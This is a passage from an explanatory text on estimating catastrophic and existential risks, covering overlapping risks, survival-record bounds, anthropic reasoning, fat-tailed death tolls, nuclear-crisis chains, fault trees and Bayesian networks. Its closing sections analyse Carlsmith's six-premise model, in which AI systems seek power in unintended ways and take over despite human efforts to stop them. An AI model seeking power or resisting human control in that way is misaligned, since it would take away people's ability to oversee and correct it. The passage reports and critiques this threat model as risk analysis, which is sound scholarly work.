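Suppose these are 10 per cent, 20 per cent and 1 per cent for the virus (the numbers are invented). Their product is 0.02 per cent, or 1 in 5,000. Halving any of the three halves the product. Cutting c from 10 to 5 per cent therefore has the same effect as cutting e from 1 to 0.5 per cent, although the first change looks ten times as large. For an asteroid big enough to darken the whole sky, g is close to 100 per cent and hardly anything would reduce it, so the money should go to prevention and resilience. The formula leaves out the ways one defence can weaken another. For example, travel restrictions might slow both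 the virus and the research on a treatment.

### Why the risks do not simply add up

With a list of risks in hand, it is tempting to add them up. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes this as the direct method: assign a probability to each way of failing, and subtract the sum from one to get the chance of success. The method works only if the items don't overlap. For two risks A and B, the correct rule is

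P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose an assessor puts the existential risk from war at 3 per cent and from engineered pandemics at 2 per cent. If 1 percentage point of each comes from the same scenario, a war in which one side uses an engineered virus, the total is 4 per cent, not 5.

Separate estimates can also be too low. Suppose a war and a pandemic each have a 20 per cent chance of happening this century, and civilisation would certainly recover from either one alone. If they are independent, the chance of both is 4 per cent. If the two together would prevent recovery one time in four, the existential risk is 1 per cent, but an assessor who studied each hazard alone would have estimated zero for both.

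Now suppose that a war would raise the chance of the pandemic to 50 per cent, by wrecking hospitals and ending cooperation between governments. The chance of both becomes 10 per cent and the existential risk 2.5 per cent. Preventing either the war or the pandemic would remove all of that risk. There is no correct way to divide the 2.5 points between them, and an assessor who credits the full amount to each has counted it twice.

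In this example the war is a risk factor, a condition that raises other risks without being an existential catastrophe itself. Weak international institutions are another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate the idea with the deadliest accident in aviation history, the collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack had closed another airport, and the diverted planes crowded the Tenerife airport so much that the usual separation between taxiing and take-off broke down. A safety review of either airport alone would probably have missed the danger. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether it is better to work on risk factors or on particular hazards.

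Systemic risk is the danger that a local failure will spread because the parts of a system depend on one another. In March 2021 a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. The same connections help in smaller emergencies, since a country with a bad harvest can import grain. But much of the world's food comes from a few staple crops and a few exporting countries, and if several of those failed together, the shortage would spread through trade to everyone else. A society can therefore get better at handling ordinary shocks while becoming more vulnerable to extreme ones.

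Some risks of this kind stay latent until another disaster sets them off. For example, governments might cool the planet by using aircraft to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a pandemic then grounded the aircraft, the warming the particles had prevented would arrive quickly, during the pandemic. A climate assessment that assumed continued flights would miss this risk, as would a pandemic assessment that left out the climate.

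Liu and colleagues take the argument furthest: they think a sufficiently fragile civilisation could collapse after a series of shocks too small to appear on any list of existential hazards, which they call a "boring apocalypse". That seems possible, but it makes the assessor's job much harder, because almost any social problem might then be relevant. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) helps somewhat to narrow the field by listing features that dangerous hazards tend to share, including a capacity to overwhelm emergency services and erode trust and cooperation.

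### A recent classification of AI risks

Specialists also classify the risks within a single field. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, covers six: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical instability. Chin describes each of them along seven dimensions:

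- intent: whether anybody means to cause the harm
- competency: whether the system does something harmful well or does something useful badly
- entity: whether humans, AI or both are responsible
- polarity: whether one agent or several are involved
- linearity: whether causes follow one another in a line or feed back on themselves
- reach: whether the harm extends to people outside the activity
- order: whether the harm is direct or a consequence of some earlier effect

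If the group in the example had used an AI system to help make its virus, the case would fall under weapons of mass destruction. Chin labels that risk intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear, internalised and first-order. The first three labels lead to measures that the other classifications would not have suggested, such as testing what a model can do and having AI companies check who their customers are.

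Two of the other labels, "internalised" and "linear", are doubtful. "Internalised" means that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved, which is plainly untrue of a pandemic. Nor is an epidemic linear, since it grows by infecting new carriers. The labels seem to fit the attack better than the pandemic that follows. Chin recommends impact assessments for harms that reach outsiders and special methods of analysis for non-linear ones, so a developer who relied on the labels would skip both.

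Other researchers have tried to compile a complete list. The AI Risk Repository, by Slattery and colleagues, contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier classifications, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). It sorts them by subject and by cause. The classification by cause records who or what is responsible, whether the harm is intentional, and when it arises, according to *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used the repository's 24 subdomains because they are meant to cover the whole field without overlapping, and experts can't sensibly rank two risks if one is part of the other. The repository may still be incomplete, because it can't include a risk that all 74 classifications missed.

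### Can any list be complete?

It is quite easy to make a set of categories complete, but hard to fill them. The origin classes in the table above cover every combination of how many people cause a catastrophe and what they knew, so even a catastrophe that nobody has thought of belongs in one of them. The "latent" class is for harm that large numbers of people are causing without knowing it, so by definition nobody can name a current example with confidence. Past examples include asbestos, which people used widely before they learned that it damaged health, and fossil fuels, which people burned on a large scale for many decades before they understood the effect on the climate.

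A known hazard can have effects that nobody has identified yet. Turco and colleagues published their paper on nuclear winter in 1983, 38 years after the first atomic bombs. A careful list of risks from 1970 would have included nuclear war but missed nuclear winter, which may be the war's deadliest consequence.

Bostrom put "something unforeseen" in all four of his 2002 categories. Among the eleven bangs, which he ranked very roughly by probability, it came seventh, below nuclear war and engineered viruses but above asteroids and natural disease. He also suggested that people may overrate scenarios that make a good story and underrate dull ones, because most people encounter end-of-the-world scenarios in films and novels.

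Ord gives unforeseen risks of human origin a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, which is a fifth of his total. This figure can hardly be more than a judgement, because nobody can examine the evidence for a danger they haven't identified. Unknown natural hazards are a partial exception, because humanity's long survival puts an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes, but there is no such record for technologies that don't exist yet.

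Horizon scanning, the organised search for early signs of new threats, can at least shrink the category of unforeseen risks. Scanners may review new research and inventions or question specialists from many fields. Avin and colleagues suggest using their classification to guide the search, by pairing critical systems with ways a threat could spread and looking for pairs that nobody has studied. They list 45 critical systems, so even six ways of spreading would give 270 pairs to check, most of which would probably be harmless or impossible. The method can also only recombine known parts, and Avin and colleagues accept that it offers no guarantee against complete surprises.

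Noticing a danger is not enough if the people who notice it don't take it seriously, or if their warning never reaches anyone with the power to act. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh quote a 2018 article by Aicardi and colleagues, who called the growing speculation about general artificial intelligence "somewhat premature" and a distraction from more pressing problems. Eight years later, that judgement looks much weaker. In 2020, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classed an AI that wipes out humanity as an "unseen" risk, on the grounds that nobody knew of a learning algorithm that could behave that way. A single repository now lists 1,725 AI risks, so it would be difficult for a developer to claim ignorance.

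If some dangers will always be missing from the list, there is a case for general protections that help whatever the cause, as a food reserve does. The isolated refuges suggested for the virus would also give people some chance of surviving a war or something that nobody predicted. But general protections can also create risks. Although closer international coordination would help against most hazards on the list, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues caution that it can increase interdependence, which helps failures spread. Taken to an extreme, it might also produce a world government that nobody could remove, which Bostrom lists among the possible causes of a crunch.

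## What can past events tell us about catastrophes that have never happened?

Once a risk is on the list, assessors still need to estimate how likely it is. Human extinction has never happened, but there are records of how long humans have survived, the smaller disasters that have struck, and the larger ones that nearly did. Assessors can learn from these records, though it is easy to read too much into them.

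### What 200,000 years of survival rules out

Suppose that natural hazards give humanity the same small chance λ of extinction every year. The chance of getting through T years is then (1 − λ)^T. When λ is small, 1 − λ is almost exactly exp(−λ), so

chance of surviving T years = exp(−λT)

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, put fossil dates into this formula. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk were 1 in 87,000, λT would be 2.3, and exp(−2.3) is 0.10, so nine out of ten species facing that risk would have died out by now. At 1 in 14,000 a year, λT is about 14 and the chance of such a long record is roughly one in a million. The true rate is therefore probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. An earlier starting date lowers both limits:

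| Record of survival | Length in years | Annual risk that leaves a 10% chance of the record | Annual risk that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, from Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, from Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

All of these are ceilings. A risk of zero would fit the record better than any of them.

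The formula gives the chance of seeing the record if the risk has a certain size, not the chance that the risk has that size. For example, someone who initially thought a rate of 1 in 87,000 was a hundred times as likely as a rate near zero would still think it was ten times as likely after learning about the fossils.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their ceilings on the human extinction rate with other evidence. The highest estimate they found for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for any one species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Even a generous count of mass extinctions, 18 in 541 million years, comes to only one every 30 million years. A human rate far above the ceilings would be odd given this evidence, though the evidence doesn't prove that the rate is low.

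### Can survivors trust their own record?

A net with six-inch holes will catch no small fish, even if the pond is full of them. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that comes from how the observer got the evidence. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the geological record has the same kind of bias. Geologists will never find traces of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit the Earth in the last million years, because such an impact would have left no one to find them.

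Ćirković and colleagues illustrate the bias with an eruption on the scale of Toba. Suppose the chance of one in a given period is 50 per cent, and the chance that humans survive it is 10 per cent. Out of 100 planets like this, 50 have no eruption, 5 have an eruption and survivors, and 45 have an eruption and no survivors. Only 5 of the 55 inhabited planets, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took that as the true rate would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the event, the larger the factor, and for events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues put no trust in the historical record.

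The bias applies to hazards that could have killed our ancestors and whose frequency people estimate mainly from traces on the Earth. It affects asteroid estimates less, because astronomers can count asteroids directly or study craters on the Moon. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* reports that this approach gave odds of 1 in 300 million per century for an extinction-level impact, compared with Ord's 1 in a million.

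Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the bias does not exist. The example of the 100 planets takes survival for granted, but survival is itself evidence about the rate. To see how much this matters, suppose the record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, which people survived. Compare two possible rates, with a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption as before:

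| | Eruption chance 1 in 2 per period | Eruption chance 1 in 11 per period |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people survive all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given that they survive | 39% | 10% |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

Among survivors, a record with one eruption favours the higher rate by about four to one, which is the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues. But survival itself favours the lower rate by about 280 to one. Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by 72 to one, and that rate equals the frequency in the record.

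Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth throughout its history and would have survived whatever happened here. The Martian can use the Earth's record to estimate the rate of volcanic eruptions. A human who has the same facts knows only one thing the Martian doesn't, which is that she is the human, and it is hard to see how that could affect the estimate.

Thomas admits that the argument depends on a disputed view of how to reason about chances when the outcome affects how many observers ever exist. Like Thomas, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) think reasoners should use all the evidence they have. Their paper, *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, is about the abundance of life in the universe. They find that a reasoner's choice of which observers to count as comparable to herself makes no real difference, so long as the group is large enough. Thomas's position seems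 stronger than the opposing one, at least for cases like the volcano.

The upper limits hardly depend on who is right. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for the bias by assuming that early humans needed some further step, such as language or science, before anyone could study the record. If that step usually takes a very long time, anyone able to study the record is bound to have a fairly long history behind them. In the simplest of their four models, the step is equally likely to happen every year. However slow they made it, the limit of 1 in 14,000 rose only to about 1 in 12,000, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

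The effect is small because, if extinctions were frequent, most species that developed science would have done so quickly and would have short survival records. If species typically lasted 1,000 years, for example, most of those that developed science would have done so within about 1,000 years. A record of 200,000 years would still be very surprising.

The result breaks down if science always takes, say, exactly 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that implausible, because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. They also looked at other apes, because if Toba had nearly wiped out humans, who survived only by luck, other species should show the damage. Most great apes show no population crash at that time.

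The doomsday argument estimates extinction risk without fossil evidence, by treating a person alive today as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Such a person is unlikely to be among the first 5 per cent, so the total number of humans is probably less than twenty times the number born so far. Beard and colleagues report that different versions give estimates ranging from a chance below 2.5 per cent of humanity dying out within 5,100 years to a 20 per cent chance within a century. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, finds a crucial flaw in the best-known version, though he thinks a related argument avoids it. Beard and colleagues rate the method very low for rigour but allow that it can supply a prior, or starting belief. Its estimates vary so widely that it is a weak source even for a prior.

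### Why a civilisation may be more fragile than a species

Humanity's survival record puts an upper limit on estimates of extinction risk from hazards that are no more dangerous now than in the Stone Age. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, objects that this leaves out much of what people should worry about, because a disaster that hunter-gatherers would have survived might still permanently destroy modern civilisation.

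Civilisation has a much shorter record than the species, at about 10,000 years. Even if it has never collapsed worldwide in that time, the same 10 per cent test rules out only annual risks above 1 in 4,300. For industrial society, which is two centuries old, the test rules out only annual risks above 1 in 87.

Solar storms are Baum's clearest example. One disrupted telegraph systems in 1859, and estimates of how often such storms occur range from once a century to once every 500 years. Stronger ones hit the Earth in 660 BCE, 775 and 994. They would have done almost no harm to people without electricity, so their survival is no evidence of how a modern country would cope. Disease is another example. A pathogen that wiped out an isolated group 50,000 years ago might have left no trace for archaeologists to find, but today travellers could carry it everywhere. Modern medicine reduces the danger,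 but nobody knows whether it outweighs the effect of travel.

The bound still shows how much of a claimed risk must come from modern conditions. If natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern life must have multiplied the danger by more than 14, or by more than 870 if the strictest ceiling is right. The risk might be that high, but anyone who claims so should be able to explain what has changed. The bound applies in full to exploding stars, which would be about as deadly whatever people did.

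### How a geological base rate can change

Even estimates of a base rate (the frequency of an event in the past) can change a great deal when researchers re-examine the record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two estimates for eruptions of at least 1,000 cubic kilometres. In 2004 Mason and colleagues put the average interval at 1.1 million years, and in 2018 Rougier and colleagues put it at 17,000 years. That raises the estimated chance of such an eruption from 1 in 11,000 per century to about 1 in 170.

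The recent past fits the shorter interval much better. Baum names four eruptions in the last 100,000 years that reached Rougier's threshold: Toba, Taupo in New Zealand, Aira in Japan and Atitlán in Guatemala. We would expect about six in that time if the interval were 17,000 years, and about 0.1 if it were 1.1 million years. But three of the four are at or only slightly above the threshold, so the count depends on how well geologists can measure the amount of material a volcano ejected tens of thousands of years ago. Geologists have disagreed about such figures before, and Beard and colleagues note that existential risk researchers often cite an estimate by Decker that many volcanologists consider pessimistic.

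The higher estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt does not imply a 65-fold increase in extinction risk, because it also means that humans have survived more eruptions. If these eruptions happen every 17,000 years, humans have lived through about twelve. An annual extinction risk below 1 in 87,000 then means that fewer than one such eruption in five would end humanity. Under the older estimate, humans would probably have faced none, so our survival would be almost no evidence of how deadly they are. The new estimate therefore makes eruptions more likely but offers some reassurance that humanity would survive one. This reassurance covers only the survival of the species, so Baum's worry about civilisation becomes more pressing.

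### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Wars, terrorist attacks and epidemics have happened often enough for researchers to fit a curve to the death tolls and extend it to disasters larger than any on record. The usual choice is a power law, in which the chance that an event kills at least x people is

P(X ≥ x) = C × x^(−a)

where C and a are constants. If a is 0.6, events ten times as deadly are always about four times as rare, whether the comparison is between 1,000 deaths and 10,000 or between a million and ten million. Very large events are therefore much less rare than they would be under a bell curve.

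*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) fits power laws to three databases of armed conflict, and the results correspond to an exponent a between 0.54 and 0.64. That small difference matters over a long extrapolation, because wars that kill a billion people would be 42 times as rare as wars that kill a million if a is 0.54, but 83 times as rare if it is 0.64.

The shape of the curve can matter even more. *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years* (2018) fits its data with a lognormal curve but does not rule out a power law, which also fits the largest wars. The tail of a lognormal curve eventually falls faster than that of any power law.

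Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, measured how much the choice of curve affects the estimate. They took 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed the attack on New York of 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people by their count, and estimated how likely an attack of that size had been. The next largest had killed about 500. They resampled the data 10,000 times and refitted the curve each time, so that a few large attacks would not decide the result. The chance of at least one such attack over the whole period was 11 per cent with a lognormal curve, 19 per cent with a stretched exponential and 30 per cent with a power law. When they also estimated from the data where the power law should begin, the chance was 35 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 18 to 67. Statistical tests could not show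 which curve was right.

The attack is not an outlier on any of the curves, which is useful to know. But their estimates differ by a factor of three, even though the attack was less than six times as large as the next largest event. Extrapolating from wars to human extinction would mean going much further beyond the data. The deadliest war on record, the Second World War, killed about 73 million people, and the world's population is more than 100 times that.

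A forecast also needs an estimate of how many attacks will occur. For the decade from 2012, Clauset and Woodard's power-law model gave a 12 per cent chance if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, and 94 per cent if there were 10,000. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians also questioned whether attacks are independent and come from the same distribution. Attackers copy each other and governments respond, so the assumption can't be strictly true. Clauset and Woodard accept this, but think the assumption holds well enough for the whole world over several decades.

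The same methods can correct a false sense of safety. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 and found a tail so heavy that the average death toll would be infinite if there were no limit on deaths. A war with ten times the deaths is only 4.6 times as rare, so larger wars add more to the average than smaller ones. After scaling every toll to the world population of 2015 and capping deaths at that population, they estimated an average of 37 million deaths for wars above their threshold of 145,000, compared with 18 million in the historical record. Most samples from such a distribution miss the very worst wars, so the historical average usually understates the true one.

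Similar reasoning applies to the "long peace" since 1945. Wars that killed at least 5 million people have come 93 years apart on average, but the gaps vary enormously. Several decades without one are therefore too few to show that such wars have become less likely, though they don't show the opposite either.

Curves fitted to epidemics are just as sensitive. Beard and colleagues mention one researcher who assumed that deaths from influenza pandemics follow an exponential distribution, while others used power laws for deaths from biological weapons. Baum cites an estimate of 1.6 per cent a year for a pandemic that kills at least 0.1 per cent of humanity. Extending this estimate to a pandemic that kills at least 10 per cent gives about 1 in 570 a year under a power law with a = 0.48, the value that *Fat tailed distributions* implies for disasters of all kinds together. An exponential distribution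 with an average toll of 1 per cent (an invented figure) gives about 1 in 1.2 million a year, which is some 2,000 times smaller. Almost all of the difference comes from an assumption about the part of the curve where there are hardly any data.

Extending a curve to extinction is harder to justify. The worst conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data, the wars of the Three Kingdoms in third-century China, killed at most 19 per cent of the world's population. Extinction would differ in kind as well as scale because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh points out, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everybody in every environment where humans live and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. A curve fitted to wars fought mostly with swords and guns can't show whether a nuclear winter would do that.

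### Learning from near misses

Near misses can provide evidence about disasters that have rarely or never happened. Beard and colleagues describe an example from Gordon Woo, in which asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year. The chance of no impact in a century is exp(−0.4), or 67 per cent, so astronomers who counted only impacts would probably record none. They could also count asteroids that pass close by. If we ignore gravity, passes within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre should be 100 times as common as impacts, because a circle ten times as wide has 100 times the area. Astronomers would expect to see about 40 such passes in a century, and dividing by 100 gives 0.4 impacts a century, which matches the true rate in the example.

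The method works because the ratio of near misses to hits can be calculated from geometry, but no theory gives that ratio for nuclear war. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with American early-warning radar, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack. Baum counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018, or one every four years, when an asteroid exploded in the atmosphere and caused some kind of military reaction. If one such incident in 1,000 would start a nuclear war, the annual risk from this source is 1 in 4,000, and if it is one in a million, the risk is 1 in 4 million. All seven ended peacefully, but this is little help in choosing between the two estimates, because by the 10 per cent test it rules out only chances above 28 per cent per incident.

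The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came much closer to war. President Kennedy put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if just one nuclear war in 1,000 would end humanity, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their upper limit of 1 in 14,000 for all natural hazards combined. But the historical record doesn't provide either of the numbers needed to calculate that risk. Kennedy's odds were one participant's judgement, and the 1 in 1,000 is only a supposition.

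## How do researchers model a risk that has no precedent?

Nobody has ever fought a full-scale nuclear war, but governments have been through crises that could have led to one. Researchers can therefore break such a war down into steps, estimate each step from whatever evidence exists for it, and multiply. For three steps A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where P(B | A) is the chance of B given that A has happened. The formula is exact, but it is easy to put in the ordinary chance of B by mistake. On a normal day in the Cold War, a firefight between American and Soviet tanks was hardly conceivable. It was much more likely in October 1961, when the two sides' tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie in Berlin and any commander there was able to open fire.

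### From a Cuban crisis to a nuclear war

In 2008 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, published what appears to be the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. To keep the task manageable, Hellman considered only crises over Cuba. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains the four steps to students:

- Something happens that could set off a crisis over Cuba. Hellman counted three such events in 50 years, or 6 per cent a year. The earliest was the American deployment of missiles in Turkey.
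- The event leads to a major crisis. One of the three did, in 1962, so the chance is a third, which gives a major crisis about once every 50 years.
- Somebody uses a nuclear weapon during the crisis. Hellman put this at 10 to 50 per cent.
- The first use grows into a full-scale war. A range of 10 to 50 per cent for this step too would match Hellman's published total.

The low values give 2% × 10% × 10% = 0.02% a year, and the high values give 2% × 50% × 50% = 0.5% a year. Hellman compares this range to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants.

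The chain shows where the evidence runs out. The first two numbers come from history, though from only three events and one crisis. For the third, Hellman had little except the opinions of people who were there. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought the odds of war were about 1 in 100, far below Kennedy's estimate of 1 in 3 or more. Hellman gave Bundy's figure less weight because the White House didn't know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. That is a good reason, but using Bundy's figure would have made the bottom of the range ten times lower.

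Hellman calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out every war that starts somewhere else, but it is a lower bound only if the Cuban figures are not too high.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman later gave a higher estimate, about 1 per cent a year, and used fewer numbers, reasoning that each extra one is another opportunity for error or unconscious bias. The world had survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence, so Hellman thought the risk was probably below 10 per cent a year. If it were as low as 0.1 per cent, present policies could continue for about a thousand years, which would include fifteen major crises at a rate of one every 66 years. Hellman thought at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war, and so chose a figure between the two limits. This argument also depends on how dangerous each crisis is. If each has a 10 per cent chance of ending in war, the chance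 that at least one of fifteen does is 79 per cent. With Bundy's 1 per cent, it is only 14 per cent, and the argument no longer supports the lower limit.

Both figures are long-run averages, and the present danger may be greater. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compares the danger to a game of Russian roulette that the world used to play once every fifteen years and has played once a year since the war in Ukraine began.

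### The dispute over laboratory pandemics

Some virologists have altered influenza viruses to learn what would make them spread more easily. To estimate the chance that such work causes a pandemic, several researchers used a model with only two steps: somebody in the laboratory catches the virus, and then biosecurity fails and the virus gets out. Beard and colleagues report that Lipsitch and Inglesby, who were critical of this research, and Fouchier, who does it, put numbers into this same model and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

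Since both sides used the same model, the whole difference must come from the numbers for those two steps. If it were split evenly, they would disagree by a factor of more than 3,000 on each. They had access to the same history of laboratory accidents but disagreed about how to use it. Fouchier argued that past rates have to be adjusted because safety standards have generally risen. That is reasonable, but such adjustments compound quickly. Suppose an assessor starts with the historical rate and allows for seven safeguards, each of which stops nine accidents out of ten. (This is an illustration, not Fouchier's calculation.) If the safeguards fail independently, the estimate falls by a factor of ten million.

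In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) judged that a research programme of moderate size would put many lives at risk even on optimistic assumptions. When risk estimates differ widely, a decision depends mostly on who has to prove their case. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, Lipsitch and co-authors consider the experiments unjustified unless an objective quantitative analysis shows otherwise. They also want assessors to count only the benefits that safer research could not provide. Comparing the experiments with safer research may be more useful, because if a safer method would teach virologists just as much, assessors don't have to settle the probability of a pandemic.

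### Fault trees

A chain describes only one route to disaster. A fault tree can include several. The analyst starts with the failure, asks what would have to happen for it to occur, and then asks the same question about each answer. An "and" gate means that all the events below it are necessary, and an "or" gate means that any one of them is enough. For events that are independent of one another,

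"and" gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ …

"or" gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) …

The American nuclear regulator published the first large-scale study of this kind, on reactor accidents, in 1975. The study also used event trees, which run the other way, from an initial fault to its possible consequences.

Here is a small fault tree for a laboratory, with invented numbers. An outbreak starts if all three of these things happen:

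- A worker catches the virus, through either
  - a needle accident (1 per cent a year), or
  - a leaking mask (2 per cent a year).
- The daily health check misses the infection (1 per cent).
- The worker doesn't stay at home, as the rules require of anyone who feels ill (1 per cent).

The "or" gate gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 2.98%. The "and" gate then gives 2.98% × 1% × 1%, or about 1 in 336,000 a year.

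Now suppose that one infection in 200 causes no symptoms. The health check looks for symptoms, so it misses these infections, and a worker who feels well has no reason to stay at home. Both safeguards therefore fail every time for these infections. Suppose also that each safeguard fails about 0.5 per cent of the time for all other infections, so that its overall failure rate is still 1 per cent. An inspector who tested either safeguard alone would notice no difference. But the chance that both fail is now about 0.5 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent, and the risk of an outbreak rises 50-fold, to 1 in 6,700 a year.

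If two safeguards each fail with probability p, and a shared cause accounts for a fraction β of those failures, the chance that both fail is roughly βp. An analyst who assumes independence gets p², which is too low by a factor of about β/p. With β = 0.5 and p = 0.01, that factor is 50. If the safeguards fail only once in 1,000 times, it is 500. The factor is largest when the safeguards appear most reliable, which is a reason to distrust any very small estimate produced by multiplying the failure probabilities of many good safeguards.

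Shared causes matter much less under an "or" gate. However closely needle accidents and leaking masks are linked, the chance of at least one is between 2 and 3 per cent.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram that can represent shared causes directly. Each circle, or node, represents something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another means the first affects the probability of the second. In the laboratory example, the analyst would add a node for whether the infection causes symptoms and draw arrows from it to both safeguards. The analyst would then give each safeguard two failure rates, 0.5 per cent with symptoms and 100 per cent without.

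Researchers can also use the network to reason backwards from new evidence. Suppose the laboratory discovers that a health check has missed an infection. Half of all missed infections are symptomless, so the chance that this one is symptomless rises from 0.5 per cent to 50 per cent. The chance that the worker also failed to stay at home rises from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. The simple fault tree would have left that chance at 1 per cent, and the laboratory might have been slow to trace the worker's contacts.

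Beard and colleagues rate Bayesian networks above fault trees for rigour and handling uncertainty, but the networks are harder to build. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. When evidence is scarce, many of these probabilities will be guesses, and the result can depend heavily on them. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they are poorly suited to modelling an arms race, in which each side reacts to the other.

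### Carlsmith's estimate for power-seeking AI

One of the best-known estimates of existential risk from AI used a plain chain. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. The argument has six premises, given here in a condensed form of the wording in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*:

1. It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation.
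2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look useful.
4. Developers deploy some power-seeking systems anyway, with very harmful results.
5. People fail to stop these systems from taking over completely.
6. The takeover destroys or severely limits humanity's potential.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied these to get about 5 per cent, then raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent in 2022. The funder Open Philanthropy asked AI safety researchers to review the report. Their median estimate was 9.15 per cent, but their estimates varied enormously, and a few were reluctant to accept the breakdown into premises at all.

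Multiplying six probabilities of 61 per cent gives about 5 per cent, and multiplying six of 68 per cent gives about 10 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether a premise like these deserves 61 or 68 per cent, so the overall estimate can double without a large change of mind.

The estimate also goes out of date as events show whether its premises are true. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists planning and carrying out complex tasks without supervision among the abilities AI systems already have. If the first two premises each began at 61 per cent and both came true, the total would rise from 5 per cent to almost 14 per cent, even if the other four probabilities stayed the same.

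### Do long chains make a risk look too small?

Multiplying enough numbers below one always gives a small answer, so critics suspect that a long chain of steps almost automatically understates the risk. Each extra step can also leave out another route to the same outcome. For example, an AI takeover might happen even if one of Carlsmith's premises were false as he stated it. Some researchers, including Nate Soares, think it makes more sense to list what has to go right. If humanity survives only by solving six problems, each with a 61 per cent chance of success, the chance of survival is 5 per cent and the chance of catastrophe is 95 per cent.

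*A Model-based Approach* replies that rewording alone changes nothing. Negating each of Carlsmith's premises and subtracting each probability from one still gives 5 per cent. The 95 per cent comes from a different theory, in which disaster is the default and all six problems have to be solved. That theory also has a bias, because it rules out muddling through, which is how humanity has survived earlier threats. The reply is right about the arithmetic, but it doesn't remove the worry about missing routes. One remedy is a shorter chain, and *A Model-based Approach* suggests three questions: when developers will build AI with general abilities like a human's, how hard it will be to give it the right goals, and how likely a takeover is if they fail.

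A separate argument for a lower estimate is that Carlsmith's inputs are so uncertain. When *A Model-based Approach* replaced each input with a wide range of possible values, the median result fell from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent. But knowing less about a danger doesn't make people safer. Suppose there are two premises, and an assessor can't decide whether each deserves 10 per cent or 90 per cent. The four possible products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 per cent. Their median is 9 per cent, but their average is 25 per cent, the same result the assessor would get by giving each premise 50 per cent. Someone who has to act needs the average, because the 81 per cent case is as likely as the 1 per cent case and matters far more.

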